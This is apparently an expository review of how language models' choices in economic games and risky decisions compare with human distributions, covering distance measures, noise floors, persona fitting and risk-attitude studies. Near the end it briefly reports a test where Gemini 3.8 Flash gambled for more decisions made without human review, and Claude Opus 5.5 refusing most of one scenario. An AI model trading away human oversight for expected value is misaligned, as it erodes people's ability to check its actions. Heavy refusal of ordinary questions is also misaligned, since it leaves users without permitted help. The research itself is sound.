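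TV = ½ Σ |*p* − *q*| = ½ (0.30 + 0.45 + 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.05) = 0.45

A distance of 0.45 means that 45% of the human answers would have to change to produce the model's distribution. The measure works well for a few unordered options, such as brands, but badly for exact amounts of money. If a model always gives 28 points and a person always gives 29, their distance is the maximum of 1 because their answers don't overlap.

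**Jensen-Shannon divergence** compares each distribution with *m*, the midpoint between them, so *m* = (*p* + *q*)/2 for each option:

JSD = ½ Σ *p* log₂(*p*/*m*) + ½ Σ *q* log₂(*q*/*m*)

An option with a share of zero in one distribution adds nothing to that distribution's sum. Here the two sums are about 0.220 and 0.364, and half their total is 0.29 bits. If somebody picks one of the two distributions by coin toss and shows you a single answer from it, that answer gives you 0.29 bits of information, on average, about which one it came from, where a full bit would identify it with certainty. The measure suits unordered options and still works when the model never picks something that people pick. The older Kullback-Leibler divergence becomes infinite in that case if its terms are weighted by the human shares.

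Published figures for this measure are easy to misread. Elle uses the Jensen-Shannon *distance*, which is the square root of the divergence and would be 0.54 here. The divergence would be 0.20 with natural logarithms instead of base 2.

Both measures ignore how far apart the options are. If the 30% of people who give nothing all gave 25 instead, the total variation distance from the original distribution would be 0.30. It would also be 0.30 if they all gave away the full 100. The **Wasserstein distance** separates these cases, at 7.5 points and 30 points, because it counts how far answers have to move. For equally spaced options, it is the size of one step multiplied by the sum of the gaps between the cumulative shares, *P* and *Q*:

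W = 25 × Σ |*P* − *Q*| = 25 × (0.30 + 0.15 + 0.10 + 0.05) = 15 points

One way to make the moves is to raise the 30% of people at zero to 25, then lower everyone at 75 and 100 to 25, along with 5% of people from 50. The upward and downward moves each average 7.5 points over the whole sample, so the two distributions have the same average. The Wasserstein distance suits amounts, ratings and other ordered answers, but it makes no sense for brands, because their order in a list is arbitrary.

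The example would score 0.85 on the 0-to-1 scale that Liu, Kaneko and Chu used for the World Values Survey. That sounds like a close match, even though 45% of the answers would have to change.

The **spread ratio** is the model's standard deviation divided by people's, which here is 11.9/27.7, or about 0.43. It requires numerical answers and shows directly whether the model varies less than the human sample. Different distributions can have a ratio of 1. Reversing the human distribution, so that 30% give everything away and 5% give nothing, would raise the average gift to 66.25 points but leave the standard deviation unchanged. A low ratio doesn't necessarily make the model unusual. The human variance in the example is 767 and the model's is 142. If differences between people accounted for the other 625, the model would vary exactly as much as the average person.

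Whether a distance counts as large depends on the question. In Moon and colleagues' noodle experiment, about 95% of people bought something. Four of the ten models bought under every promotion, so they showed no reaction to the promotions. Yet their Jensen-Shannon divergence from people was only 0.025, compared with 0.209 for a 50–50 guess.

Simple baselines make a distance easier to interpret. For the number of packs, Moon and colleagues included a baseline that always gave the human average for each promotion. Its averages matched the human ones by construction, but its Wasserstein distance from the human answers was still 2.67 packs. Eight of the ten models had a smaller distance, but none came close to the 0.64 packs achieved by repeating the overall human distribution.

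### Separating the average from the spread

Zhang, Zhang and Zhao also report the differences in mean and standard deviation between the model's choices and the human ones, because a single distance doesn't show whether the model's choices are too high, too low or too uniform. In the gift example, these differences are 0 and 15.8 points.

A variant of the Wasserstein distance allows an exact split. It squares the length of each move before averaging, which gives W₂², and for numerical answers:

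W₂² = (difference of means)² + (difference of standard deviations)² + a remainder for shape

For the gifts, this is 437.5 = 0 + 248.8 + 188.7. Differences in spread account for 57% of the squared distance and shape for the other 43%. The shape term is large because human answers pile up at 0 and 50, and stretching the model's two neighbouring amounts would not reproduce that pattern.

The two teams that split the gap between model and human choices this way reached opposite conclusions. In four of Zhang, Zhang and Zhao's nine experiments, the difference in spread accounted for more than 70% of the distance between LLaMA-70B's choices and people's. In one of them, people ordering stock for a high-profit product chose a wide range of quantities, while four of the strongest models mostly chose a few.

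Zhang, Chen and colleagues instead attributed about 92% of the squared gap between models and people to the difference in their means. They put 150,000 queries to each model, scored the answers on ten basic values, such as power and tradition, and compared the scores with those of about 95,000 respondents to the World Values Survey. Eleven of the 21 models they examined most closely also varied less than the people of any single country, but this narrow spread contributed less to the gap than the difference in means did.

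I expect results to differ between ordering stock and expressing values, but part of the contrast comes from squaring, which increases the larger component's share of the total. A 92–8 split after squaring corresponds to roughly 77–23 before it. Zhang, Chen and colleagues also treated the distributions as bell-shaped, so their split attributes none of the distance to differences in shape.

### How much of the distance is chance

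With *n* independent runs, an estimated share *p* has a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For a 50% share and 50 runs, this is about 7 percentage points, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 64%. Reducing the standard error to 2 points takes 625 runs. Unanimous results are uncertain too. GPT-4 split the money equally in all 30 of Mei and colleagues' runs, but a model that did something else 9% of the time would still split it equally every time in about one of every 17 sets of 30 runs.

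Chance also inflates distances. Two samples from the same population almost never match exactly, and since a distance can't be negative, the errors don't cancel out. Researchers therefore need to estimate the *noise floor*, the distance that two samples from the same human population would show by chance. They draw two samples at random from the human answers, putting each answer back after drawing it. One sample should be as large as the original human sample and the other as large as the number of model runs. They measure the distance between the two samples and repeat this a few thousand times. If the model's distance is larger than 95% of these distances, chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

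In the gift example, two samples of 50 people would differ on average by about 0.14 in total variation and 6 points in Wasserstein distance. With 200 people in each sample, they would differ by about 0.07 and 3 points. The model's distances of 0.45 and 15 points are well above those between human samples of either size. But a model with a total variation distance of 0.15 after 50 runs would be about as close to people as another group of 50 people.

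Separate human studies can provide a more realistic floor. At least two sites had run each of the nine business experiments, so Zhang, Zhang and Zhao could compare the models' distances from people with the distances between sites. The distances between sites reflect real differences between their participants as well as chance. Zhang, Chen and colleagues used a looser benchmark, the largest distance between any two countries in the World Values Survey, which was 0.484. Most models were further than that from even the country they matched best.

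More runs of the same prompt don't reduce the uncertainty that comes from its wording. Suppose five equally reasonable wordings produce shares of 30%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 70%. The average is 50%, and its standard error across wordings is about 7 points, however many runs each share is based on. A thousand runs of one wording would give a precise estimate for that wording, but most readers have a broader question in mind. More runs also don't reduce the uncertainty that comes from the choice of questions. Grief-Albert and colleagues calculated their margins of error by resampling the survey questions, and Moon and colleagues did so by resampling the promotions.

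A small study can easily miss a real difference. Suppose 50% of people share the money and the model would do so 60% of the time in the long run. A standard significance test on 50 runs would fail to detect this gap roughly 70% of the time. If the model shared in 60% of those runs, the result would not be significant, yet the data would be compatible with a long-run rate anywhere from 4 points below the human rate to 24 points above it. Tests that compare whole distributions, such as the Anderson-Darling test, have the same limitation. Comparing averages is even worse for the gift example, since it would show no difference even with a million runs.

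To support a claim that a model and people choose alike, a researcher has to use equivalence testing, which means deciding in advance how small a gap would be unimportant and then showing that the true gap is smaller. If the limit is 5 percentage points, the usual method requires the entire 90% confidence interval for the gap to lie within 5 points of zero. With 50 runs and a share near 50%, the interval extends almost 12 points on either side, so the study can't show equivalence even if the model's share exactly equals the human one. Showing it would take at least 271 runs, and more if the human share is itself estimated from a sample.

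## Economic games: sharing, trust and cooperation

Economic games suit this kind of comparison because every choice is an amount of money or one of a few actions, and a selfish player's best move is usually easy to work out. Mei and colleagues used six of these games in a 2023 study that many later studies take as their starting point.

- In the dictator game, one player divides $100 with another, who has no say.
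- In the ultimatum game, one player proposes a split of $100 and the other accepts or rejects it. After a rejection, neither gets anything, so a selfish responder would accept any positive amount.
- In the trust game, an investor sends part of $100 to a banker, who receives triple the amount and decides how much to return.
- In the public goods game, each of the four players receives an amount equal to half of the common pool, so a dollar contributed costs its giver 50 cents and earns the group two dollars.
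- In the bomb risk game, a player chooses how many of 100 boxes to open. Each opened box pays, but one box hides a bomb that wipes out the winnings.
- In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting (exploiting the other player) pays more whatever the other player does, but two cooperators earn more in total than any other pair.

### How ChatGPT played

Mei and colleagues tested the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and found that the free and paid website versions of ChatGPT behaved much like these two. Each model played every role at least 30 times, in separate conversations and with the same instructions as the human players. The human choices came from the MobLab classroom data.

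| | People | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dictator: average gift out of $100 | $26 | $35 | $50 |
| Trust: average return by the banker, out of $150 | $59 | $113 | $89 |
| Prisoner's dilemma: cooperation in the first round | 45% | 77% | 92% |

Many people gave nothing as dictators, returned nothing as bankers or contributed nothing to the public good, but neither model ever did. This generosity lowered GPT-4's earnings in the prisoner's dilemma, where it could expect about $205 in the first round against a human player, compared with $345 for a typical person. Its partner could expect $531. If GPT-4 cooperated in the first round and the other player defected, GPT-4 always defected in the second, but it often went back to cooperating later even if the other player kept defecting.

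In the ultimatum game, GPT-4 always offered $50. As the responder, its most common minimum acceptable offer was $1, which fewer than a fifth of people would take, but a second cluster of its answers was at $50. When prompted to act as a mathematician, it mostly accepted $1, and as a legislator it mostly required $50.

As an investor in the trust game, GPT-4 usually sent about half of its money, whereas people tended towards the extremes and a sizeable group sent everything. In the bomb risk game, both models usually opened 50 boxes, which gives the highest expected payoff. People's choices varied much more, and one group opened a single box.

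Mei and colleagues then looked for a goal that would produce these choices. They assumed that a player maximises

*b* × own payoff + (1 − *b*) × partner's payoff

where *b* = 1 describes a purely selfish player and *b* = 0 one who cares only about the partner. For each value of *b*, they calculated the best score that any choice could achieve against human partners, and how far short of it the model's choices fell. The average squared shortfall was smallest at *b* = 0.5 for both models, so they acted as if they were maximising the average of the two players' payoffs. The best value for people was 0.6, but the formula predicted people less well.

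This formula can't explain GPT-4's equal splits in the dictator game, because the two payoffs always add up to $100 and so every split scores 50 when *b* = 0.5. Mei and colleagues therefore also tried a version that takes the square root of each payoff, averages the roots and squares the result. An equal split still scores 50, but keeping everything scores only 25. In the ultimatum game, by contrast, pure self-interest fitted best. An equal offer is good for the proposer too, since people rarely reject it. GPT-4 could expect to earn $46 as a proposer, compared with about $34 for human proposers.

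### The behavioural Turing test

Alan Turing proposed that a machine passes for human if a judge who questions it and a person cannot tell which is which. Mei and colleagues turned this into the comparison of random draws mentioned earlier, which they ran separately for each role:

1. Draw one of the model's choices at random, and one person's choice.
2. Look up how common each choice is among people.
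3. Count a win for the model if its choice is the more common one, a loss if the person's is, and a tie if they are equally common.
4. Repeat this many times, and compare the result with what happens when both choices come from people.

Averaged over the games, GPT-4 won 45.2% of pairings, tied 23.5% and lost 31.3%. GPT-3.5 won 30.0% and lost 45.3%, while a randomly chosen person won 39.5% and lost the same share. Mei and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 passes the test and GPT-3.5 fails it.

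A model that always makes the same choice can beat a random person on this test. In the worked example with invented gifts, 30% of people gave nothing, 20% gave 25 points, 40% gave 50, 5% gave 75 and 5% gave 100. The table compares two models with these people, and the last column shows each model's total variation distance from them.

| Player | Wins | Ties | Losses | Distance from people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
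| Model that always gives 50 | 60% | 40% | 0% | 0.60 |
| Model that gives 25 (65% of runs) or 50 (35%) | 27.5% | 27% | 45.5% | 0.45 |
| Randomly chosen person | 35% | 30% | 35% | 0 |

The model that always gives 50 never loses, because no other gift is as common among people. The other model fails the test, even though its choices are closer to the human distribution. GPT-4's actual results as a proposer in the ultimatum game were almost the same as those of the model that always gives 50. It offered $50 every time, won 66.1% of pairings, tied 33.9% and lost none.

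Mei and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that a model which always makes the most common human choice can only win or tie, but that a judge who also knew the model's habits would pick it out. In the example, such a judge would identify the model in the 60% of pairings where the person did not give 50. Mei and colleagues kept the simpler test because Turing's judge has no prior knowledge of the machine.

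They also thought the concentration was useful for making decisions, because it makes a chatbot predictable, but they worried about a loss of diversity in personalities and strategies.

*How Different AI Chatbots Behave?* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a later paper by some of the same researchers, gave the six games to models from OpenAI, Meta, Google, Anthropic and Mistral, and added a comparison of whole distributions. Llama 3.1 405B won the largest share of Turing test pairings, 46.4%. However, a June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 came closest to the human distribution by Wasserstein distance, probably because its choices were relatively varied. The GPT-3.5 family had failed the original test, and even this version was still far from the human distribution.

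### Strategic reasoning in the 11–20 game

The 11–20 money request game tests how far a player thinks ahead, while sharing games mostly test how a player values other people's money. Two players each ask for a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20 and receive what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other also gets a 20-shekel bonus.

Asking for 20 guarantees 20. A player who expects the other to do that should ask for 19 and collect 39. A player who expects 19 should ask for 18, and one who expects 18 should ask for 17. Economists therefore treat the distance below 20 as a rough count of reasoning steps. Arad and Rubinstein introduced the game in 2012 and ran it with 108 people, who most often asked for 17, which corresponds to three steps.

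*Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates* (Gao, Burtch and colleagues, 2024) ran the game 1,000 times with each of eight models, including GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 3 Opus and several versions of Llama. The more advanced models mostly asked for 19 or 20, which reflects one step of reasoning or none, but GPT-3.5's requests varied even more than people's. All eight distributions differed from the human one by more than chance could explain.

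Models can make high requests for reasons other than failing to think ahead. When Gao and colleagues asked for reasons, Claude 3 Opus answered that a larger number was fairer because it let the opponent gain more. Some models misread the rules as giving a bonus for asking for one shekel *more*. GPT-4 said it chose 19 because of loss aversion, but it also chose 19 in a variant that fixed the cost of asking for less, so its explanation is doubtful.

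Gao and colleagues also tried to make the models' requests more human. Persona prompts based on 143 American participants did not make the requests more varied. When the prompt contained sample answers, the requests clustered around them. Giving GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 the original research paper brought their requests closer to people's, but a clear difference remained. Only GPT-4o, after further training on the original players' choices and reasons, produced a distribution that did not differ significantly from the human one. This is weak evidence of human-like reasoning because the model had been trained on those players' choices.

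Models may have looked better in an older game, the beauty contest, because they were familiar with it. In that game, players try to guess a set fraction of the average guess. The models could reproduce its instructions in 75–100% of attempts, but could almost never reproduce those for the 11–20 game.

One later model, Qwen3-32B, came close to the human distribution in Bin Tareaf's tests. Its requests were only about 0.6 shekels away on average, while the ten other models with results were 1.5 to 5.7 shekels away. But Bin Tareaf also changed the payoffs of the ultimatum game so that a responder who rejected an offer received 40 points, which made it profitable to reject any offer below 40. Qwen3-32B rejected offers of up to 30 points but accepted 33 and 37. This cut-off is close to the one people use in the ordinary game, so the model may have been following a remembered pattern instead of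 working out the new payoffs. Only one of the twelve models used the correct cut-off, and it was the only one with special training in reasoning.

### Whether the generosity lasted

Later models have mostly remained generous when dividing money. Their cooperation rates vary far more and often fall when a model reasons before answering.

In *Benevolent Dictators?*, Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025) gave the dictator game to eight models, including GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, in ten neutral wordings. Most models typically split the money equally. When they didn't, they usually gave away more than half, although Qwen 2.5 was more often selfish. Gemini gave more as the sum grew, whereas people tend to give less, and it was far more generous when the currency was called "BTC" than when it was called "Bitcoin".

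*Нейросети значительно охотнее человека готовы помочь с финансами* (2026), a report in the Russian newspaper Российская газета, describes similar results from researchers at the Higher School of Economics in Perm. The models gave 41–68% more than people did, or roughly 40–50% of the money. When the rules allowed the dictator to take money from the other player, the models did so 29% less often than people did.

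Models also choose uniformly in simpler games. *General Social Agents* (2025) replicated six experiments in which a dictator picks one of two fixed ways to split money. People divided fairly evenly between the options in all but one experiment, while the model without a persona strongly favoured the same side in nearly every experiment.

Models play these games differently when they reason first. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, compared four pairs of models, with one model in each pair writing out its reasoning before answering. They ran each game 100 times, and the prisoner's dilemma had a single round.

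| Models, without and with reasoning | Average dictator gift | Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o and o1 | 50% → 42% | 95% → 16% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and its Thinking version | 47% → 30% | 96% → 3% |
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | 49% → 28% | 3% → 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without and with extended thinking | 41% → 32% | 100% → 96% |

DeepSeek R1 gave about 28% on average, as people do, but the standard deviation of its gifts was only 4 percentage points. Most of its gifts must therefore have been close to 28%, whereas more than a third of people give nothing.

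The paired models may differ in more than reasoning, so Li and Shirado also made GPT-4o reason in steps. Its cooperation in a public goods game fell from 96% with no extra steps to 33% with fifteen. This is good evidence that reasoning can reduce cooperation, but Claude's small drop shows that it doesn't always have a large effect. Lower cooperation also reduced group earnings. Over ten rounds, groups of four GPT-4o players earned 3,932 points on average, while groups of four o1 players earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than its GPT-4o partners by contributing less.

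*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) has the widest comparison, covering 25 models and 38 games. Cooperation rates in the prisoner's dilemma ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. The rates were between 69% and 71.5% for Anthropic's four larger models, 56.8% for Gemini 3 Flash, and 48.4% for GPT-5.4.

It is hard to predict from one version of a model how cooperative the next will be. Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50.3% in GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% in GPT-5 Nano, while among Google's Flash models it rose from 8.3% to 56.8%. All three companies have since released newer models.

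Affonso cites an average human cooperation rate of about 37%, but that figure comes from single-round games. The models played repeated games against one another and against fixed strategies such as always defecting, so their rates also depend on their opponents. The last round of a repeated game is a fairer comparison, because nobody can retaliate afterwards. People's cooperation typically falls to 10–20% by then. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the last round, while Gemini 3 Pro stayed above 54% through the ninth round and dropped to zero in the tenth.

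Small open models also often cooperate much more or much less than people do. In Bin Tareaf's repeated prisoner's dilemma, ten of twelve models cooperated in at least 73% of rounds and the other two in at most 7%. Average cooperation rates in human studies range from 20% to 50%. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) reports a human cooperation rate of 28.5% in games where partners keep changing, while several of its five small models cooperated more than 80% of the time.

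A single cooperation rate doesn't show how a model reacts to its situation. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) tested how nine models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, responded when told how similar their partner was to them. Most went from always defecting at 0% similarity to always cooperating at 100%. Language models seem less sensitive to some incentives that affect people. In *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), they cooperated at high rates but hardly responded to the reward for cooperating or to the chance of another round.

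*Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (Teo, 2026) reviewed fifteen comparisons from 2022 to 2026 and found that models were usually fairer, more cooperative or closer to the game-theoretic solution than people. Teo argues that models retrieve the textbook answer, while people fall short of it because they have limited time and attention. This explanation fits the results of the beauty contest, and perhaps the reasoning models that defect. It doesn't fit the dictator game or the early prisoner's dilemma results, because the textbook answer is to keep everything in the first game and to defect in the second. Post-training that rewards helpful and fair answers is a more plausible cause of the models' generosity, although these experiments don't isolate its effect.

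### Fitting a model to people with type vectors

Researchers can also deliberately make a model's choices more varied. Jackson, Manning and colleagues (2026) did this in *Modeling Human Behavior with Type Vectors Using AI* by writing persona prompts from *type vectors*, which are lists of trait intensities. For example, the vector (2, 4) can be written in the prompt as "Altruism: 2 out of 5, Risk Aversion: 4 out of 5". The model then reads the instructions for a game and chooses.

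They used five traits: altruism, fairness, risk aversion, strategic sophistication and trust. Five levels of each trait give 3,125 possible types. For each game, they searched for the mixture of types whose combined choices had the smallest Wasserstein distance from the human choices. The human data were 119,147 decisions by 78,657 MobLab players in ten roles, and the main model was GPT-4.1.

Without a type vector, GPT-4.1's choices generally fell on one or two points. Three traits reproduced most of the human spread in most games, and adding the other two improved the fit only a little.

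- Risk aversion helped most on its own and improved the fit in every role. It mattered most where a player could lose money, as in the bomb risk game or when investing in a stranger.
- Strategic sophistication captured how far players think ahead. Higher levels lowered guesses in the beauty contest but had no effect on offers or responses in the ultimatum game.
- Trust improved the fit further once the other two were in place.

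Altruism and fairness still matter in some games, and fairness was the best single trait for matching gifts in the dictator game. But a mixture of types that differ only in the other three traits can produce much the same range of gifts.

Jackson and colleagues chose a separate mixture for each game after seeing the human answers, so a close fit to the distribution is not very surprising. Matching individuals is a harder test, because a single type has to account for everything a person did. Among 1,734 people who played at least five roles, the default model's choices differed from the typical person's by 29% of the available range, and those of the best types with one trait differed by 13%. For 448 people, no type came within 10%.

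Predicting people's choices in a game not used for fitting is harder still. Jackson and colleagues chose each person's type from their choices in the other games and used it to predict their choice in the game left out. With the best number of traits for each game, the errors were 11% larger than those of a statistical model trained on other people's choices in that game. Using a randomly chosen person's answer as the prediction gave errors 43% larger. This is good evidence that the types capture something stable about people, at least across games of this kind. *BehaviorBench* (2026) sets a similar prediction task for newer models, including Claude Opus 5.

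Trait names may not affect the model's choices in the way their ordinary meanings suggest. Jackson and colleagues found that even a single irrelevant trait, such as a preference for the colour orange, improved the fit to individuals, because changing its level varied the model's choices and so gave the search more of them to select from. Adding more irrelevant traits soon stopped helping, and two or more economic traits fitted better than the same number of irrelevant ones.

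## Decisions under risk

*Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) offered language models a choice between a sure amount of between 5 and 15 tokens and a gamble with a 50% chance of paying 20 tokens and otherwise nothing. The gamble's *expected value*, its average payoff over many plays, is 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 0 = 10 tokens. A *risk-neutral* player picks whichever option is worth more on average, so they gamble when the sure amount is 9 and take the sure amount when it is 11. A *risk-averse* player gives up some expected value for certainty and might accept a sure 8, while a *risk-seeking* player might turn down a sure 12.

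A player's *certainty equivalent* is the sure amount they value exactly as much as the gamble. If the gamble's expected value is 10 tokens, someone whose certainty equivalent is 8 gives up 2 tokens, or 20% of the expected value, to avoid the risk. People tend to be risk-averse when they stand to gain money. That isn't a mistake, because losing $1,000 can hurt more than winning $1,000 helps.

### Separating perceived danger from the choice

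Suppose two nurses assign different priorities to the same patient. One may think the patient is in more danger, or they may agree on the danger but differ in how cautious they are. Only the second case is a difference in *risk attitude*. In *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2026) tried to tell these cases apart by recording both a danger rating from 0 to 100 and a choice. They tested six models and 100 people on three simulated tasks.

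- In the drone task, the player steered across a grid with walls and a hidden sideways wind, then rated how dangerous the flight had been. Players who spent more of their moves correcting course, and fewer moving forward, counted as more cautious.
- In the triage task, the player watched a patient's vital signs change, rated the patient's risk and assigned one of five urgency levels.
- In the investment task, the player saw recent prices for three assets, rated the risk of the market and divided money among the assets. A larger share in the most volatile asset counted as more aggressive.

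Sun and colleagues put every choice on a scale from 1 (most cautious) to 5 (most aggressive). For triage, the scale was the urgency level. For the other two tasks, an algorithm sorted the pooled choices of people and models into five groups.

They then used *ordered logistic regression*, which estimates how the probability of each category changes with the danger rating. With *x* as the rating divided by 100 and *Y* as the choice:

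log [P(*Y* ≤ *k*) / P(*Y* > *k*)] = *θₖ* − *βx*, for *k* = 1, 2, 3, 4

The four values of *θ* set the boundaries between categories, and *β* measures how strongly choices respond to perceived danger. A negative *β* means that more danger leads to more caution. If *θ₂* is −2 and *β* is −4, for example, the probability of a choice in the two most cautious categories is 12% at a danger rating of 0, 50% at a rating of 50 and 88% at a rating of 100.

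The fitted probabilities give an expected choice, *E*(*x*), at each danger rating. The measure of risk attitude is the area under that curve:

Risk attitude = ∫₀¹ *E*(*x*) d*x*

This score is a player's expected choice averaged over all possible ratings, so it lies between 1 and 5. A player whose expected choice falls in a straight line from 5 at no danger to 1 at maximum danger scores 3. A player whose line falls from 4 to 1 instead scores 2.5, because they choose more cautiously at every rating below the maximum.

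The method assumes that a rating of 60 means the same thing to everybody, which is hard to check. The area also covers ratings that a player may never have given, where the curve is extrapolated. In the drone task, players gave their rating after the flight, so a cautious pilot who hit fewer walls may have rated the same course as safer. The drone results therefore separate perception from choice less well than the others.

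### Consistency within and across tasks

Sun and colleagues checked that the models' answers were stable by giving each model the same situation 30 times, with no memory of earlier runs, at each of three levels of danger in each task. In the table, the second column is the standard deviation of the danger ratings as a percentage of their mean, and the third is how often a model made its most common choice when its ratings were similar. Both are averages over the three tasks. The ranks come from a separate set of 100 trials per task and run from 1 (most cautious) to 6 (most aggressive).

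| Model | Variation in ratings | Most common choice | Drone rank | Triage rank | Investment rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.2% | 99.7% | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.0% | 95.3% | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 7.0% | 88.0% | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Qwen3 Max | 20.2% | 96.3% | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.1% | 87.7% | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Grok 4 | 16.1% | 80.3% | 6 | 1 | 1 |

Qwen3 Max's high variation comes almost entirely from the drone task, where the variation was 52%. Grok 4's choices were less stable. In triage, it made its most common choice only 66% of the time when its danger ratings were similar.

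Grok 4 was also the most aggressive model in the drone task and the most cautious in the other two. The other five models have the same order in all three tasks. If the three orders were unrelated, the chance that removing some one model would leave the other five in the same order in all three tasks would be less than 1 in 2,400. This is strong evidence that most of these models keep the same relative risk attitude across tasks. But anyone who had tested Grok 4 only on triage and investment would have wrongly expected it to be the most cautious of the six in the drone task.

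The models' ranking by *β*, their sensitivity to rising danger, changed across tasks. A model's general caution is therefore a better guide to its behaviour in a new task than its *β*.

### Six models against 100 people

Sun and colleagues also report that the models fall in a narrow range near the human average, while people range from very cautious to very aggressive. They show this in a graph but give no number for the spread of either group.

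A group of six will usually cover a narrower range than a group of 100, even if both come from the same population. According to SPC for Excel's *Control Chart Constants*, the distance between the lowest and highest random draws from a normal distribution averages 2.5 standard deviations for six draws and 5.0 for 100. Six randomly chosen people would therefore look about half as varied as the full human sample.

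Six randomly chosen people can also fall much closer together by chance. About one such group in 20 spans less than 1.25 standard deviations, a quarter of the typical range for 100 people. Unless the models span less than that, their narrow range is weak evidence that they differ from people. It also isn't surprising that they fall near the human average, since the average of six random people would usually be within 0.8 standard deviations of it.

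Measurement error may also exaggerate the difference. Each model completed 100 trials per task, while people had at most 15 minutes for each task. If people completed fewer trials, their scores were less precise, which would make people look more varied than they are. In the extreme case where the errors were as large as the real differences between people, the measured human spread would be 41% too wide.

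A fair test would repeatedly draw six people at random from the 100 and count how often they were as close together as the six models. Sun and colleagues have published the data, so anyone can run this test. The test should use equal numbers of trials for people and models, or correct both for measurement error. The standard deviation is a better measure of spread than the range because it doesn't keep increasing with sample size. With six models, the typical error in the estimated standard deviation is about 31% of the true value, and reducing it to 10% would take about 50 reasonably independent models.

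Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025) studied 50 models in *AI as Decision-Maker* and describe the models' risk preferences in economic tasks as diverse and stable. In *AI with attitude?*, an October 2026 article from the University of Florida, Sun's co-author Eric Jing Du discusses a follow-up study with the same three kinds of task. Du says the team wondered whether models would show a "similarly big variation" to people, and that the models did. The narrow band may still be real, but the evidence for it is currently weak.

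### The trend towards risk neutrality

Mikaelson and colleagues studied how steady models' risk attitudes are and how these attitudes have changed between generations. Their study had no human participants. They call a model *stable* if its answers don't depend on irrelevant details, such as the order of the options, and *consistent* if its attitude stays the same when the decision changes, for example when the stakes rise. Stability is almost always desirable, but consistency may not be, because people often want more caution with their pension than with a small bet.

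To measure stability, they offered the 20-token gamble against each of eleven sure amounts 50 times. They estimated the certainty equivalent and checked how much it varied across repeated runs, formats and wordings. They also tested four leading models on 37 rewordings with the same information and 31 versions with an extra sentence, such as a statement that a financial adviser would review the answer.

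Among OpenAI's full-size models, the certainty equivalent rose from 7.6 tokens for GPT-4.1 to 9.3 for GPT-5.1 and 9.5 for GPT-5.6. On this test, 9.5 indicates risk neutrality, because the sure amounts were whole numbers and a model that switches between 9 and 10 is scored as 9.5. Newer models' answers also varied less. Wording barely affected GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6, and their certainty equivalents had a standard deviation of at most 0.03 tokens over repeated runs.

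Claude Opus 5 was the exception, with a standard deviation of 0.31 tokens. Its certainty equivalent moved by almost 1.5 tokens depending on whether the eleven sure amounts appeared together or in separate conversations. The paper calls Opus 5 "more stable" than the others, but the paper's figures show the opposite, because lower numbers on these measures mean greater stability.

Some stable models became more risk-averse as the stakes rose. When the gamble's expected value increased from $10 to $10 million, GPT-5.6 Sol went from giving up none of that value for certainty to giving up about 8%. Claude Sonnet 5 went from 10% to 24%, so it would have taken a sure $7.6 million over an even chance of $5 million or $15 million. People also tend to become more risk-averse as real stakes rise. Two smaller models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 4 Maverick, stayed close to risk-neutral throughout.

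Some models also changed their choices according to who would receive the tokens. The table shows certainty equivalents for a 20-token gamble.

| Model | For itself | For a person | For another AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.1 | 8.0 | 9.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 9.6 | 7.8 | 9.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.5 |

Five of the nine models chose differently depending on the recipient, and all five were most cautious when choosing for a person. That caution may be based on a reasonable guess about what people want. GPT-5.6 Sol made no distinction between recipients, even when Mikaelson and colleagues added that each token was worth $10 to the person.

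The last part of the test used 13 short scenarios about topics such as farming, medicine and an AI's own resources. Most models were close to risk-neutral in nearly all of them, but Opus 5 was strongly risk-averse in six. In one of them, an AI could either make 14 of every 100 decisions without human review or accept an even chance of making 80 or only 10. The gamble averages 45, but in a sample answer Opus 5 chose the sure 14, arguing that independence was not something to maximise. Gemini 3.8 Flash compared the two averages and took the gamble even when the sure option was 34.

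Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that newer models are more stable because they more often calculate the expected value and act on it. The expected value stays the same when the question is reworded. Most of the older models could also do the arithmetic, but they more often went against the result because of the story. Among GPT answers that followed the expected value, the share that never engaged with the scenario rose from 35% for GPT-4o to 93% for GPT-5.6. These figures come from the models' written explanations, which may not reflect what produced the choice.

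The trend has exceptions. Llama 4 and GLM-5.2 were more risk-averse than their predecessors on purely numerical gambles. Claude Opus 5.5 refused so many questions that Mikaelson and colleagues left it out of the main analysis. In the scenario about an AI's independence, it refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% when the sure option came first. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, found some risk aversion in all twelve models they tested on a portfolio task, although the models' preferences shifted with the prompt.

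All the gambles in Mikaelson and colleagues' tests had 50–50 odds, so the tests can't show whether models give too much weight to small probabilities. People often do, which is one reason they buy lottery tickets.

### Risk-neutral, yet close to the human average

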